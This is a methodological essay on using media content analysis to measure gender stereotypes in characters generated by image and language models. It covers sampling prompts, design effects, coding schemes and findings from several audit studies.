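# Using media content analysis to measure gender stereotypes in AI-generated characters

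## What content analysis measures and what changes when a model is the author

In content analysis, researchers called coders apply fixed written rules to media material and count the results. Scholars of gender have used the method for about half a century to describe the people in television, film, advertising and games, including how many are women, what work they do, what they wear and who speaks. *A multimodal understanding of the role of sound and music*, a study of toy marketing, says content analysis has become the media industry's standard way of assessing gender representation, partly because it costs little and because numbers carry prestige.

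In 2022 the public gained access to realistic text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written prompt. Researchers soon began to apply content analysis to generated characters, meaning any person or person-like figure that an image model draws, a story-writing model narrates or a role-play chatbot speaks as. Much of the method works for these characters too, but some of it depends on facts about films that nobody needed to write down. Those facts are easiest to see in a small example.

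### Ten films, counted

Suppose a researcher wants to know how popular films portray women, and she decides to study the ten highest-grossing films of the year. She still needs rules for which films to include. *Associations Between Media Representations of Physical, Personality, and Social Attributes by Gender* (León González, Infantes-Paniagua and colleagues, 2020) started from a box-office list of animated films and kept only those with at least three human-shaped characters. It included only the highest-earning film from any series, so the sample had just one *Shrek* film. That left 24 films and 130 characters.

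Next she needs a unit of analysis, the thing that gets one row in her spreadsheet. It could be a film, a character, an image or a line of dialogue. Janstova's (2025) codebook for feature films uses the whole film. The researcher here chooses the speaking character and takes her definition from *Inequality in 800 Popular Films* (Smith, 2016), a study by the University of Southern California group now called the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative. Anyone who says even one audible word or is named in the film counts. A crowd shouting in unison gets no row. A character who changes age, sex, race or type partway through, like the Genie in *Aladdin*, gets a new row for each change.

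These rules matter because the result depends on the unit counted. Suppose women are 70 of the 200 speaking characters in the ten films (35%), play five of the ten leads (50%), and speak 1,000 of the 4,000 lines (25%). All three figures are correct measures of women's share.

Differences in which characters get counted may explain why two American teams that study the hundred top-grossing films each year report different results. For 2025, the Annenberg team found that women had 33.6% of speaking roles, according to TheWrap's *Only One-Third of Speaking Roles in 2025's Top Films Were Women*. *It's a Man's (Celluloid) World* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Women in Television and Film, puts the share at 38% for the same year. The Center coded a little over 1,900 characters, about 19 a film. Annenberg's *Inequality in 1,600 Popular Films* (Smith, Pieper and Wheeler, 2023) coded 4,218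 characters in the top films of 2022, about 42 a film. Judging from these totals, the Center is probably leaving out many of the smallest parts, which seem to go disproportionately to men. In the 2022 sample, 44% of the films had a girl or woman as lead or co-lead, but only 34.6% of all speaking characters were female. The Center also omits foreign films and re-issues, which could account for some of the gap.

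Once she has settled the unit, the researcher writes a codebook that defines each variable, its categories, and how to choose between them. Hers has three variables: the character's perceived gender, meaning the gender a viewer would ascribe to the character; whether the film shows the character at work; and whether the character wears revealing clothes. A good codebook also includes rules for when there is too little evidence to decide or a variable doesn't apply. Smith's coders could enter "can't tell" for the parental status of someone who says one word in a coffee shop, and "not applicable" for the clothing of an animal with only fur. León González and colleagues made "average" the default for attractiveness and allowed "attractive" only where the film gave grounds for it, chiefly the admiration of other characters. That rule limits how much the coder's own taste affects the data.

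A careless codebook can determine a finding before coding begins. In *The gendered behaviors displayed by Disney protagonists*, Clarke, Hine and colleagues (2024) point to an earlier scheme for Disney princess films that classed the code "shows emotion" as feminine. The coders applied it only to princes, because princesses showed emotion so constantly that recording it seemed unreasonable, and it turned out to be the princes' most frequent behaviour. Some of the apparent femininity of Disney princes may therefore come from the scheme. Clarke and colleagues replaced the code with several narrower ones, such as "sad" and "angry/frustrated", within a list of 52 behaviours that applied to both sexes.

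Researchers then train the coders. Smith's coders had about six weeks of classroom training. The two lead coders on the Disney study practised on films outside the sample, to keep their early mistakes out of the results. Before trusting the data, the researcher has at least two people code the same material separately and calculates how far they agree, usually with a coefficient that corrects for chance. León González and colleagues had two coders watch the same four films, found the agreement good enough, and divided the other twenty between them. In Smith's study, three coders watched each film. They easily agreed on a character's sex but had more trouble agreeing on who counted as a character. In the hardest film, two coders agreed on only 60% of the character rows.

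The researcher then counts how the characters are portrayed. In her films, 28 of the 70 women (40%) and 78 of the 130 men (60%) are shown at work, while 21 women (30%) and 13 men (10%) wear revealing clothes. To say that any of this is biased, she needs a baseline, a standard for comparison. Women have 35% of the roles, which is below parity but might look different compared with their share of the workforce or of the roles in last year's films.

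The media scholar Rosalind Gill, quoted in *A multimodal understanding of the role of sound and music*, objects that content analysis "tells us little about the images it examines" beyond how often they occur. The objection is fair when a codebook has few variables. Coders would record "woman, revealing clothes, yes" whether the film presents her as a sexual object or mocks people who see her that way. Adding variables can capture part of that difference, but it makes the coders' decisions harder.

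### Three families of codes

In 1979, George Gerbner and Nancy Signorielli found that men had outnumbered women by 2.5 to 1 on American prime-time television over the previous decade. *Content Analysis of Gender Roles in Media* (Collins, 2011) cites this finding in a review of two special issues of the journal *Sex Roles*. Nine of the 18 empirical studies in those issues compared how often women and men appeared, and all nine found women underrepresented in at least one kind of content. *The Context of Current Content Analysis of Gender Roles* (Rudy, Popova and Linz, 2010), which introduces the same issues, lists four reasons for doing this work: to gather evidence for feminist arguments, to compare media with real life, to predict the material's effects on its audience, and to learn how the people who make it shape its content.

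The codes from this research fall into roughly three groups. Role codes record who a character is and what the character does. The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Gender*, an overview of its work since 2005, includes parental status, romantic relationships, occupations and their prestige. Behaviour codes, such as the Disney code "sad", also belong in this group.

Codes for visual objectification or ornamentation record whether the material shows a character as something to look at, through dress, nudity, adornment, pose, framing or gaze. Many of the pose categories come from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on advertisements. A study of best-selling console games, reviewed by Collins, shows why researchers wanted these codes as well as a headcount. Only 70 of the 489 characters were female, and 41% of those wore revealing clothes.

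Dialogue codes record who speaks, for how long, to whom and about what. Software can now do part of this work. The Geena Davis Institute, which studies gender in entertainment, uses it to measure screen time and speaking time, alongside human coding.

### Who appears, and how they appear

Studies of generated characters usually sort their findings into representational bias, a skew in who appears, and presentational bias, a skew in how those people look or behave. Döring, Le and Shevtsova (2026), who published a codebook for AI-generated images, illustrate the first with a request for "a doctor" that yields mostly White men, and the second with a model whose pictures of women tend to show them slim, young, smiling and at home.

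The distinction matters because the number of women and the way they are portrayed can change independently. Collins describes a comparison of television advertising across several countries in which South Korea was the only one that did not under-represent women, yet its advertisements still overwhelmingly cast women as housekeepers and men as professionals. Collins warns that adding women without changing how media portray them could make matters worse. For example, if the ten imaginary films had 130 women instead of 70, and 30% still wore revealing clothes, the number of women dressed that way would rise from 21 to 39.

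The definition of representational bias is also open to dispute. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) define it relative to the presence of women and minorities in society, while Döring and colleagues ask whether the images represent the full diversity of humans. A model that drew women as a fifth of its firefighters could be judged biased under one definition but not the other.

In the codebook, Döring and colleagues have coders record a figure as female-appearing, male-appearing, non-binary or gender-diverse-appearing, or not codable. The word "appearing" is accurate because a generated figure has no gender beyond the one viewers perceive. Coders then note whether a woman looks sexualised, smiles, has long hair, or wears a dress or skirt. Because these last four codes apply only to women, they can show how often generated women fit a stereotype. Showing that women smile more than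 men would require coding men for smiling too.

In *Smiling Women Pitching Down*, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured both biases in 15,300 images from DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI model, covering 153 occupations. They compared these images with census figures on the American workforce and pictures from Google Images. The title describes the presentational result, women smiling with their heads tilted down. DALL-E 2 is long out of date, so the rates may not describe current models, but the study's design is still a useful template.

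### How a model produces a character

Most text-to-image models work by diffusion. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and adjust a neural network until it can estimate, guided by the caption, which part of each noisy picture is noise. To make a new picture, the system starts with pure noise. The network estimates what to remove so that the rest will fit the prompt, the system removes a little of it, and the process repeats, often dozens of times. Rough shapes appear first, followed by a face and then smaller details such as the buttons on a coat.

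The prompt "a doctor at work" doesn't specify gender, age, hair or expression. These depend on the patterns the network learned in training and on the random speckle the image starts from. A random number generator makes the speckle from a number called the seed, so a new seed produces a new doctor. Using the same seed, prompt, model version and all the same settings will normally produce the same doctor again.

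A language model writes a character one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. For example, when a story has reached "The surgeon dried", the model might give "his" a probability of 70% and "her" 30%. If the system draws "her", that word affects every later probability, and the surgeon will most likely remain a woman for the rest of the story. Another run of the same prompt may produce a man.

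A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At the lowest temperature, the system always picks the most likely token, so in this example a 70% probability of "his" produces a male surgeon in every run. The proportion of men among generated surgeons therefore depends on both the model and its settings.

Role-play chatbots use the same process. The developer or the user describes the character, the model writes the character's lines, and each reply from the user becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next line. Some newer image systems also build pictures piece by piece, much as a language model builds sentences.

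Companies filter training data, block some requests, and sometimes intervene to make the people in generated pictures more diverse. Döring and colleagues describe users who asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and received Black and Asian women in German uniform. A coder who sees only the finished picture cannot tell whether a feature came from the training data or from a later correction.

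### What the older method takes for granted

Film researchers rarely had to defend the four assumptions below, because films come close enough to meeting them.

- The body of work is finished and finite. Smith and colleagues draw up each year's list only when no film still in cinemas can add to its domestic earnings. After that the hundred films stay the same hundred. When the team noticed that its character totals for 2020 to 2022 looked low, it went back, watched all 300 films again and found people whom the coders had missed. The percentages hardly moved.

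- The work has an identifiable maker. Films carry credits, so a researcher can compare portrayals by who made them. In 2022 girls and women had 44.3% of the speaking roles in films with a woman director and 33.4% in the rest. That comparison cannot prove that the directors caused the difference, since studios may hire women for different kinds of film. It does identify people who made decisions, and whom a critic can ask to make other ones.

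- Many people see the same thing. Researchers sample top-grossing films because large audiences watched them, and watched the same scenes that the coders did. Clarke and colleagues concede that box-office takings are an imperfect measure of influence, but consider them the most practical measure of reach. Any argument from a count to an effect on viewers relies on this overlap between what coders saw and what the public saw.

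- The characters exist before the researcher looks. A tired coder may miss the waiter with one line, but the waiter is in the film all the same, and a second coder can find him. Two teams that disagree about the number of women can sit down with the same recording. The researcher decides which characters to write down, and her decision has no effect on which characters are there.

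## Choosing a sample when the characters do not exist until someone asks

To draw a sample, a researcher needs a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be selected. Film researchers take theirs from box-office records, such as the year's 100 top-grossing films. An image model has no such list. It will generate new images of surgeons for as long as someone keeps asking, so the images a researcher collects are not a fraction of any fixed total.

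The researcher can, however, define a procedure and sample from it. The procedure fixes the model version, prompt, language and settings, and uses a new seed for each picture. It produces pictures of women at some stable rate, which she can estimate more precisely by generating more pictures. Changing the prompt or the model version creates a different procedure with its own rate.

Researchers now study three kinds of material: images they generate themselves, images that users have posted on social media, and prompts that users write, studied without the images. Döring and colleagues point out in their codebook that only researchers who generate their own images can record the requests a system refuses.

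### What one added word does

Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 15,000 images of hospital staff with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The prompt "a surgeon" often produced a group scene, so they asked for "a portrait of a surgeon" and put a string of photographic terms in front to keep out cartoons. They used five jobs and five wordings: no added word, "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" and "neutral". Each model produced 100 images for every combination of job and wording, and the researchers sorted them by hand into male and female. They replaced the 68 images that showed both a man and a woman, or nobody.

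Some of the raw counts, as men per 100 images:

| Model and job | No added word | "Corporate" | "Beautiful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, surgeon | 17 | 67 | 5 |
| FLUX.1-dev, cardiologist | 90 | 96 | 43 |
| HiDream-I1-dev, hospital director | 72 | 25 | 15 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, paramedic | 82 | 72 | 20 |
| Qwen-Image, surgeon | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All six models, nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FLUX.1-dev draws surgeons mostly as men when asked for corporate portraits, but five in six are women when the prompt omits the word "corporate". Two auditors could therefore report opposite results, each correct for the prompt they used.

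Leaving out the nurses, there are 24 combinations of model and job. Adding "beautiful" lowered the number of men in 18 of them, and in the other six all 100 images stayed male. "Corporate" had a less consistent effect than Vandewiele and colleagues suggest when they write that it reinforces male depictions. It did so for all four jobs in FLUX.1-dev, but across the 24 combinations the number of men rose in seven and fell in ten, compared with no added word. Many of those changes were only a point or two, and some counts were already at 100. But the number of men among HiDream's hospital directors fell from 72 to 25, so a word's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another.

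The nurses are a useful reminder that wording doesn't always matter. The six models drew 3,000 of them without a single man.

Adjectives that describe personality can also change the proportion of women and men. Weinmann and colleagues got fewer women than men when they asked for a "competent person" and more women than men when they asked for a "person" or a "warm person".

The language of the prompt can also change how much gender bias an audit finds. Rinner (2025), writing for the Technical University of Munich, describes a comparison of nine languages by Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues. Switching from French to Spanish substantially increased gender bias, although both languages mark gender in job titles in the same way. The researchers found no clear link between a language's grammar and the strength of the bias, so results from an English audit can't be adjusted for other languages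 using a rule based on grammar.

### Words the user never typed

In many recent image systems, a language model first processes the user's request along with the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt. It interprets the request and adds detail, and the image generator works from the result. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied this stage using neutral requests such as "A botanist". They decoded the intermediate representation into text and found gendered words that no user had written. Far fewer appeared when they removed the system prompt. The people in the finished images matched the demographic details in the decoded text 64% of the time, so this stage seems to explain part of the skew, with much of it still coming from the image generator.

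When a service adds instructions to a prompt, a researcher who types "a botanist" is sampling the response to a longer text that she may never see. With an open-weight model, she can read, record or remove the system prompt. Vandewiele and colleagues left out closed services such as DALL-E 3 because the company hides the added instructions and the settings, and can change either without notice.

### Many images of a few prompts, or a few images of many

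Researchers can audit a model's output for one prompt, such as "a portrait of a surgeon", or for a population of prompts, such as all requests for a person at work. For a single prompt, 100 images are enough to estimate the share of women to within about ten percentage points, or more precisely if the share is far from half. But those images provide almost no information about how the model depicts bakers or judges.

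Audits often report a large number of images as if it settled both questions. Suppose a researcher generates 50 images from each of 30 prompts and finds that half of the 1,500 people are women. Her margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way if the images were independent draws, but images from the same prompt resemble each other. If the first three plumbers are men, the fourth probably is too, so generating him adds little information.

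Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. At 0, two images from the same prompt are no more alike in gender than two images from different prompts. At 1, every prompt produces only men or only women. For *m* images per prompt, the loss of information is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

With 50 images per prompt and a correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.6 = 30.4. Dividing 1,500 by 30.4 gives about 49, so her 1,500 images carry about as much information about the population of prompts as 49 independent images would. The margin of error is about 14 points.

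The raw counts from Vandewiele and colleagues give correlations of about 0.6 and higher between images from the same prompt. When asked for the five hospital jobs with no added word, FLUX.1-dev drew 90, 20, 0, 4 and 17 men per hundred images, a correlation of about 0.6. For Qwen-Image the correlation is 1, because each of the five prompts gave either all men or all women, so a second image from the same prompt adds no information about gender. Five hospital jobs are a small and stereotyped set, and other prompts could well give lower values. Still, high agreement within a prompt is common. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) tested 40 profession prompts on three models, and 14 of the prompts produced only one gender in all three.

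The remedy is to spend the same budget on more prompts. Here is what 1,500 images buy at a correlation of 0.6, if about half the figures are women:

| Prompts | Images per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent images | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | 30.4 | 49 | 14.0 |
| 150 | 10 | 6.4 | 234 | 6.4 |
| 300 | 5 | 3.4 | 441 | 4.7 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,500 | 2.5 |

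Generating more images from the original 30 prompts would hardly help. As the number per prompt grows, the equivalent number of independent images approaches 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 but never exceeds it. *Pixels of Prejudice*, a study of news imagery, used a better design for this purpose, with 1,200 DALL-E 3 images from 300 prompts, or four each. At the same correlation of 0.6, those would be equivalent to about 429 independent images.

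Film researchers have a milder version of the problem. Chi, Jamalova and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Sharpens Gender Gaps*, studied 734 lead characters from 160 American films. They warn that their significance tests probably understate the uncertainty because characters from the same film are not independent. Their sample averages fewer than five characters per film, compared with 50 images per prompt in the example.

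Different prompts may not be fully independent either. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender, 2025) describes images that closely resemble each other across many unrelated prompts. A model may produce one of these when a prompt contains terms it doesn't know, because it is trained to return an image for any request. Where this happens, even the corrected figure is too generous.

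### Who chooses the prompts

The calculation also assumes that the 30 prompts are a random draw from the population the researcher cares about. Usually she thought of them herself or had a language model write them, and a design effect does not correct for bias in how the prompts were chosen. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early open model, drew 53% men when people had compiled the occupation prompts and 69% when a language model had written them.

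Plitsis and colleagues also built a tool that searches for prompts that produce gender-skewed images. A language model, instructed not to mention gender, writes each prompt a piece at a time. At each step, classifiers use the image model's internal activity to estimate how male or female the resulting pictures will be, and the search keeps wordings that sound natural and skew the result. For example, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raises the share of men from 65% to 95%. On a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias, the human-compiled prompts produced 49% men, while the prompts from the search averaged 76%.

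Those requests are worst cases that the search picked for their effect, so they can't be used to estimate how often people type such requests. They do prove that ordinary-sounding requests can undo a correction, which matters when deciding whether to call a model debiased.

### Images that users share

Researchers can avoid choosing the prompts themselves by collecting characters that users have already generated. Xie, Tan and Díaz-Soloaga (2025), in *Perpetuating sex gaze in the digital era*, did this on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They searched posts from January 2023 to August 2024 for five terms, such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion", each paired with the Chinese word for "female", and found 950 posts. They removed duplicates, posts without images and posts whose images were declared to be human-made, which left 513 posts and 1,204 images containing women. They then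 kept only the images that a detector rated at least 90% likely to be AI-generated. The final sample was 823 images with 734 distinct female figures.

The coders classed 49% of the women as youths and another 40% as juveniles. Of the figures, 78% had long hair, 78% had large eyes, and 91% stood in the centre of the picture. But 57% showed no exposed skin, which Xie and colleagues contrast with the scantily dressed women of Western advertising.

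The Weibo sample is good evidence of what someone searching the site for AI-generated women would have found. It can't show how often AI images depict women, because every search was for women. It is also weak evidence of change over time. Xie and colleagues argue that the women's looks grew more uniform, but 85% of the images date from early 2023, leaving only about 110 figures for the rest of the period.

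The harder problem is telling whether a stereotype came from the model or the user, because the finished picture looks the same either way. In the sample, 67% of East Asian faces had light skin, against 48% of Western faces, and Xie and colleagues read this as structural bias in the generation. They may be right, but a user could have typed "fair skin", or not mentioned skin at all and posted the palest of ten women the model generated.

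The same doubt applies to *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025), a content analysis of AI images that members of a public Facebook group had shared. According to the title, the images amplified conventional ways of displaying femininity, but the posts can't establish whether the model or the members were responsible.

Gender stereotypes in generated characters often come from both the user's prompt and the model. Adding the word "beautiful" to a request for a portrait of a cardiologist reduces the number of men FLUX.1-dev generates from 90 in 100 to 43. The user chose the word but didn't ask for a woman, so the link between beauty and women comes from the model.

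A researcher who has the prompts can separate what the user requested from what the model added. She can code only the features the prompt left open, so that long hair counts as the model's choice only if the user didn't request it. She can also run the user's prompt again without its adjectives and compare the results. Both methods require a collection that stores each image with its prompt, such as DiffusionDB, a public archive of 14 million Stable Diffusion images that users made through the chat platform Discord.

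### The prompts users write

Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, used the text prompts in DiffusionDB, about 1.8 million from 10,380 users. They searched for words such as "man", "guy", "woman" and "girl", and removed prompts that mentioned both genders. Of the remaining prompts, 67.8% described women and 32.2% described men. The words most typical of prompts for women included "beautiful", "sexy" and "bikini", while those for men included "handsome", "beard" and "bald". Surprisingly, "engineer" was also among the words typical of prompts for women.

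A model that followed these prompts and added no bias of its own would produce a set of characters that was two-thirds female and included many beautiful women. A content analysis of those characters would find many stereotypes, all of which came from the users.

The archive's users were early enthusiasts, probably young and at ease with technology, so its two-thirds figure is historical and not an estimate for today's much larger public. The prompts are also clustered by user, because the average user contributed about 175 of them and people repeat themselves. The data don't include users' gender, so nobody can tell whether men and women asked for different things.

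Later work on other platforms finds similar language. *Prompting A Beautiful Young Woman* (Moriarty, 2025), a master's thesis on the image generator Midjourney, found prompts and images that present women as young, white and passive, and men as active and strong. *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, a study of more than three million prompts, found that users concentrate on surface aesthetics and conventional imagery.

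In China, the 2026 study *'Doll-like' girls and 'narrow-waisted' men* analysed more than 2,000 prompts from the image platform Jimeng, all with explicit gender markers. Terms such as "doll-like", "innocently seductive style" and "sleep" were typical of prompts for female figures, while "business", "battle armor" and "staring" were typical of prompts for male figures. But "androgynous", "narrow waist" and "light/fair skin" were also typical of the male prompts, so users can break stereotypes as well as repeat them. A coder who saw only the pictures might attribute this softer masculinity to Jimeng's model when users had asked for it.

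The Jimeng study and the one by Asadchy and Schich both kept only prompts that name a gender, because those show what the user wanted. But an audit also needs the prompts they left out, which show the model's own defaults. Someone who asks for "a surgeon" leaves the gender and other details to the model. A fairly complete audit would draw a random sample of real prompts, keep the ungendered ones, and generate a few images from each. Its results would then apply to a population of prompts that people actually wrote.

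### Who sees the characters

A film researcher can weight her count of characters by audience size. Suppose two films have equally large casts, and half the characters are women in the first, which ten million people saw, while a fifth are women in the second, which one million saw. The plain average is 35% women, but the average weighted by viewers is 47%. Where ticket figures are missing, votes on a film site can serve as a rough substitute. The films in the sample by Chi and colleagues had a median of about 76,000 votes on IMDb.

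Most attempts to infer public attitudes from such counts rely on cultivation theory, which George Gerbner and Larry Gross set out in the 1970s. It holds that long exposure to consistent media messages shapes how audiences understand the world, until certain attitudes feel natural and widely shared. This effect depends on repetition, consistency and a large common audience.

Even films may not be consistent. Chi and colleagues had a language model play each of their 734 characters and answer survey questions about gender. The answers showed wider gaps between men and women than real Americans' answers did, and varied more from decade to decade. The researchers take this as a sign that films send less uniform messages than the theory assumes. This evidence is only tentative because, as they acknowledge, the answers reflect the language model's own tendencies as well as the scripts.

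The assumption of a common audience is weak for generated characters, because the person who asked for a picture may be the only one who sees it. Only the research team may have seen the 15,000 hospital portraits before publication. Nobody outside the companies knows how often people request a picture of a surgeon, or how many others see the result. Counting such images shows what a model tends to produce, but linking that to what a society comes to believe requires usage data that researchers mostly don't have.

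A reasonable reply is that users who see different pictures can still see the same pattern. Qwen-Image drew 500 surgeons under five different wordings, and all 500 were men. If thousands of users separately ask it for a surgeon, they will see different faces but very likely the same gender, which is close to the consistent message that cultivation theory requires. The reply is much weaker for FLUX.1-dev, where the message depends on whether the user types "corporate".

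Images can also affect the person who sees them. Stanford's business school describes an experiment in which volunteers looked up 22 occupations, either as pictures on Google Images or as text on Google News, and then rated how male or female each seemed. Those who searched for pictures showed stronger gender associations, which were still detectable three days later. But these volunteers saw images that other people had made. Someone who types "beautiful young woman" into an image generator already has that idea in mind, so if their beliefs and their pictures are linked, either could have influenced the other.

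Shared images are closer to the film case because posts have viewers. A study like the Weibo one could weight each figure by views or reposts, much as a film researcher uses ticket sales, to describe what people saw.

### How soon a result goes out of date

Vandewiele and colleagues chose five of the six highest-ranked open-weight models on a public leaderboard in September 2025 and added Stable Diffusion XL because it was still widely used. The leaderboard is about the closest thing the field has to a box-office chart, although it ranks models by which pictures voters prefer rather than by how many people see the pictures. The top model had come out that month. FLUX.1-dev was about a year old, and Park and colleagues were soon testing its successor, FLUX.2.

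Results from FLUX.1 may not hold for FLUX.2. Park and colleagues class FLUX.1 as a system without a language model in front of the image generator, and FLUX.2 as a system with one. They ran 1,024 prompts through eight models, with ten images per prompt, and on average the systems with a language model produced more skewed images. Their score combines gender with age, ethnicity and appearance, and measures distance from an even spread, so it can't be used to tell whether FLUX.2 still draws most surgeons as women. Finding out would require generating a new sample.

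Collecting images from users makes the delay longer. Most of the Weibo pictures were more than two years old when the study appeared in 2025. Age is less of a problem for an open-weight model, because anyone who has kept the files and settings can rerun the audit to check it. If a company retires or quietly changes a closed model, anyone checking the audit can recount only the characters the researchers saved.

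## Coding gender roles: who a character is, what they do and who holds power

A coder watching a film finds every role variable in the film itself. For example, she may learn that a woman is a lawyer, answers to a male partner and wins her case. With a generated picture, the prompt has often fixed some of these variables in advance. If the researcher typed "a portrait of a surgeon", she chose the occupation, and only the surgeon's gender is a finding. Before interpreting any role code, it helps to know which variables the prompt set.

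### Gender, when the story never says "he" or "she"

In film, gender is one of the easier variables to code, as Smith's coders found. In print, coders use names, titles and pronouns, and most human characters in English texts get a pronoun within a few sentences.

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal announces that it must go somewhere. The prompt breaks off at "Upon arriving" and doesn't indicate the animal's gender. They varied the animal (seven kinds), the place (a farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, and collected 23,800 short continuations. They chose animals partly because earlier research had found more gender bias in human-written stories about animals than in those about people.

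The codebook had four categories: masculine pronouns, feminine pronouns, neutral pronouns ("it" or "they"), and no pronoun at all, as when a story repeats "the pig". A program identified which pronouns referred to the animal, so that a "her" referring to a farmer, for example, wasn't counted. Its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 200 stories.

For comparison, they used an earlier survey in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story. That survey included only the river version, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories.

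| Stories | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, all four places | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |
| Models, river only | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| People, river only | 39.9% | 13.4% | 46.7% |

Finkley and colleagues write that the models were six times less likely than people to create a feminine animal. That figure covers all four places, and the ratio for the river alone is about five. The survey respondents were readers of a data journalism site who chose to take part, so they may not represent people in general.

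If the researchers had used a codebook with only two categories, male and female, they would have had to drop every story without a gendered pronoun, which is more than half of them. The rest are 95% masculine, compared with 75% for the people's stories. Both figures are correct, but a reader would not learn from them that the models usually left the animal without a gender.

The two-category codebook would also make very different models look alike. Among gendered stories, Mistral Medium's animals are 99% masculine and GPT-5.1's are 97%. But across all stories, GPT-5.1 wrote a masculine animal in 65% and Mistral in only 28%, because Mistral called most of its animals "it".

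A researcher who tracked only the masculine share of all stories would make the opposite mistake and miss that feminine animals had nearly disappeared from the models' stories. The masculine share is 40.6% for models and 39.9% for people, so she might conclude that the two are equally biased.

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models towards neutral language to reduce bias, and they argue that this ends up erasing feminine characters. They didn't test that explanation. The models may instead be following ordinary English, in which a pig is often an "it". Only two of the 23,800 stories used "they" for a single character, so the models' neutral language is not the kind people use to include non-binary characters. The researchers had no stories about humans to compare, so the result may not apply to human characters.

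In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) analysed 148,082 simple children's stories from five models. They counted gendered words from a list of 14,255, including first names, and scored each story by subtracting the female share of those words from the male share. Only 127 stories had to be excluded because they were ungendered, so dropping them did little harm. With no personality trait in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.43, meaning about 72% of the gendered words in an average story were male. Asking for a trait that psychologists class as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, lowered the score by about 0.21, while asking for a stereotypically masculine trait raised it by about 0.10.

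That score covers every character in the story, so a tale about a girl and her three brothers could count as mostly male even though the girl is the protagonist. Coders therefore still need a separate code for the protagonist.

### Occupations, and the 2022 baseline

Film coders record an occupation when a character mentions a job or does one on screen. Because they take both job and gender from the film, they can calculate what share of women have jobs and what share of lawyers are women. An auditor who names the job in the prompt can calculate only the second.

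In *Gender stereotypes in AI-generated images*, García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro (2023) took this approach in the autumn of 2022. They borrowed 37 occupations from a study of Ugandan adolescents' job stereotypes. They entered each occupation twice, collected nine images each time, and rated all 666 images as not, moderately or strongly stereotypical.

For 22 of the 37 occupations (59%), the AI generated characters of only one gender. It generated only men for 14 occupations, including pilot, politician and carpenter, and only women for eight, including nurse, secretary and hotel manager. The adolescents had strongly stereotyped 35% of the occupations, and García-Ull and Melero-Lázaro concluded that AI increases stereotyping.

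The counts are useful as history, but the comparison is weak because one percentage describes what teenagers believe about jobs and the other describes how often 18 pictures of a job all show the same gender. The rating scale also mixes stereotype with uniformity. The all-female hotel managers counted as strongly stereotypical, although the teenagers hadn't strongly associated that job with women. A better rule would have coders count women and men first, then compare the result with a list of stereotypes written beforehand.

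It is also unclear which model the results describe. The paper names DALL-E 2 throughout, but according to its method section the images came from the web page of DALL-E mini, a much smaller model from different developers.

### Laundry, babies, money and lawns

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,217 prompts, of which only 575 are about occupations. Another 1,405 describe everyday activities, drawn from American crowd workers' accounts of things they had recently done. The rest put a person in one of 737 places or beside one of 500 objects. This range makes the study much closer to a film codebook, which can also record what characters do at home.

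None of the prompts specifies a gender. Each came in five wordings, beginning with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Girrbach and colleagues ran every wording 40 times on each of five open models, two Flux and three Stable Diffusion, producing 3,217,000 images.

Software then found each person in an image and cut out that part of the picture. A second model, which can answer questions about images, labelled the cutout female, male or unclear. Cutting people out made the model less likely to label someone female because of a kitchen in the background. The model's labels matched human labels for 228 of the 229 images in an existing set.

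The researchers removed images that showed no people, no one whose gender was clear, or both a man and a woman. If a model had fewer than 100 of its 200 images left for a prompt, they also dropped that prompt for that model. After this, 2,293,295 images remained. For each prompt, they calculated the share of images that showed women, then averaged the results for groups of similar prompts across the five models.

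| Area | Group of prompts | Images showing women |
|---|---|---|
| Household | Laundry | 68% |
| Household | Washing dishes | 66% |
| Household | Cleaning the bathroom | 62% |
| Household | Vacuuming and other cleaning | 56% |
| Household | Mowing the lawn | 15% |
| Household | Outside work | 5% |
| Care | Nursing jobs | 96% |
| Care | Looking after a baby | 88% |
| Money and work | Job interviews | 41% |
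| Money and work | Regular work | 34% |
| Money and work | Making money or worrying about it | 24% |
| Manual work | Car maintenance | 8% |
| Manual work | Construction jobs | 1% |
| Manual work | Installation jobs | 0% |

The household results show the familiar division of women indoors and men outdoors. The indoor chores are much less one-sided than the manual jobs, since about a third of the people doing laundry are men but almost nobody on a building site is a woman. The models drew more men than women overall, so the 68% female majority for laundry is further from their usual output than it would be if they drew men and women equally often.

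Women were the majority in only three of the 20 groups of prompts about work and money: teaching, working with animals and writing. An audit of job titles would probably miss this pattern, because some of the groups, such as "worrying about money", aren't occupations.

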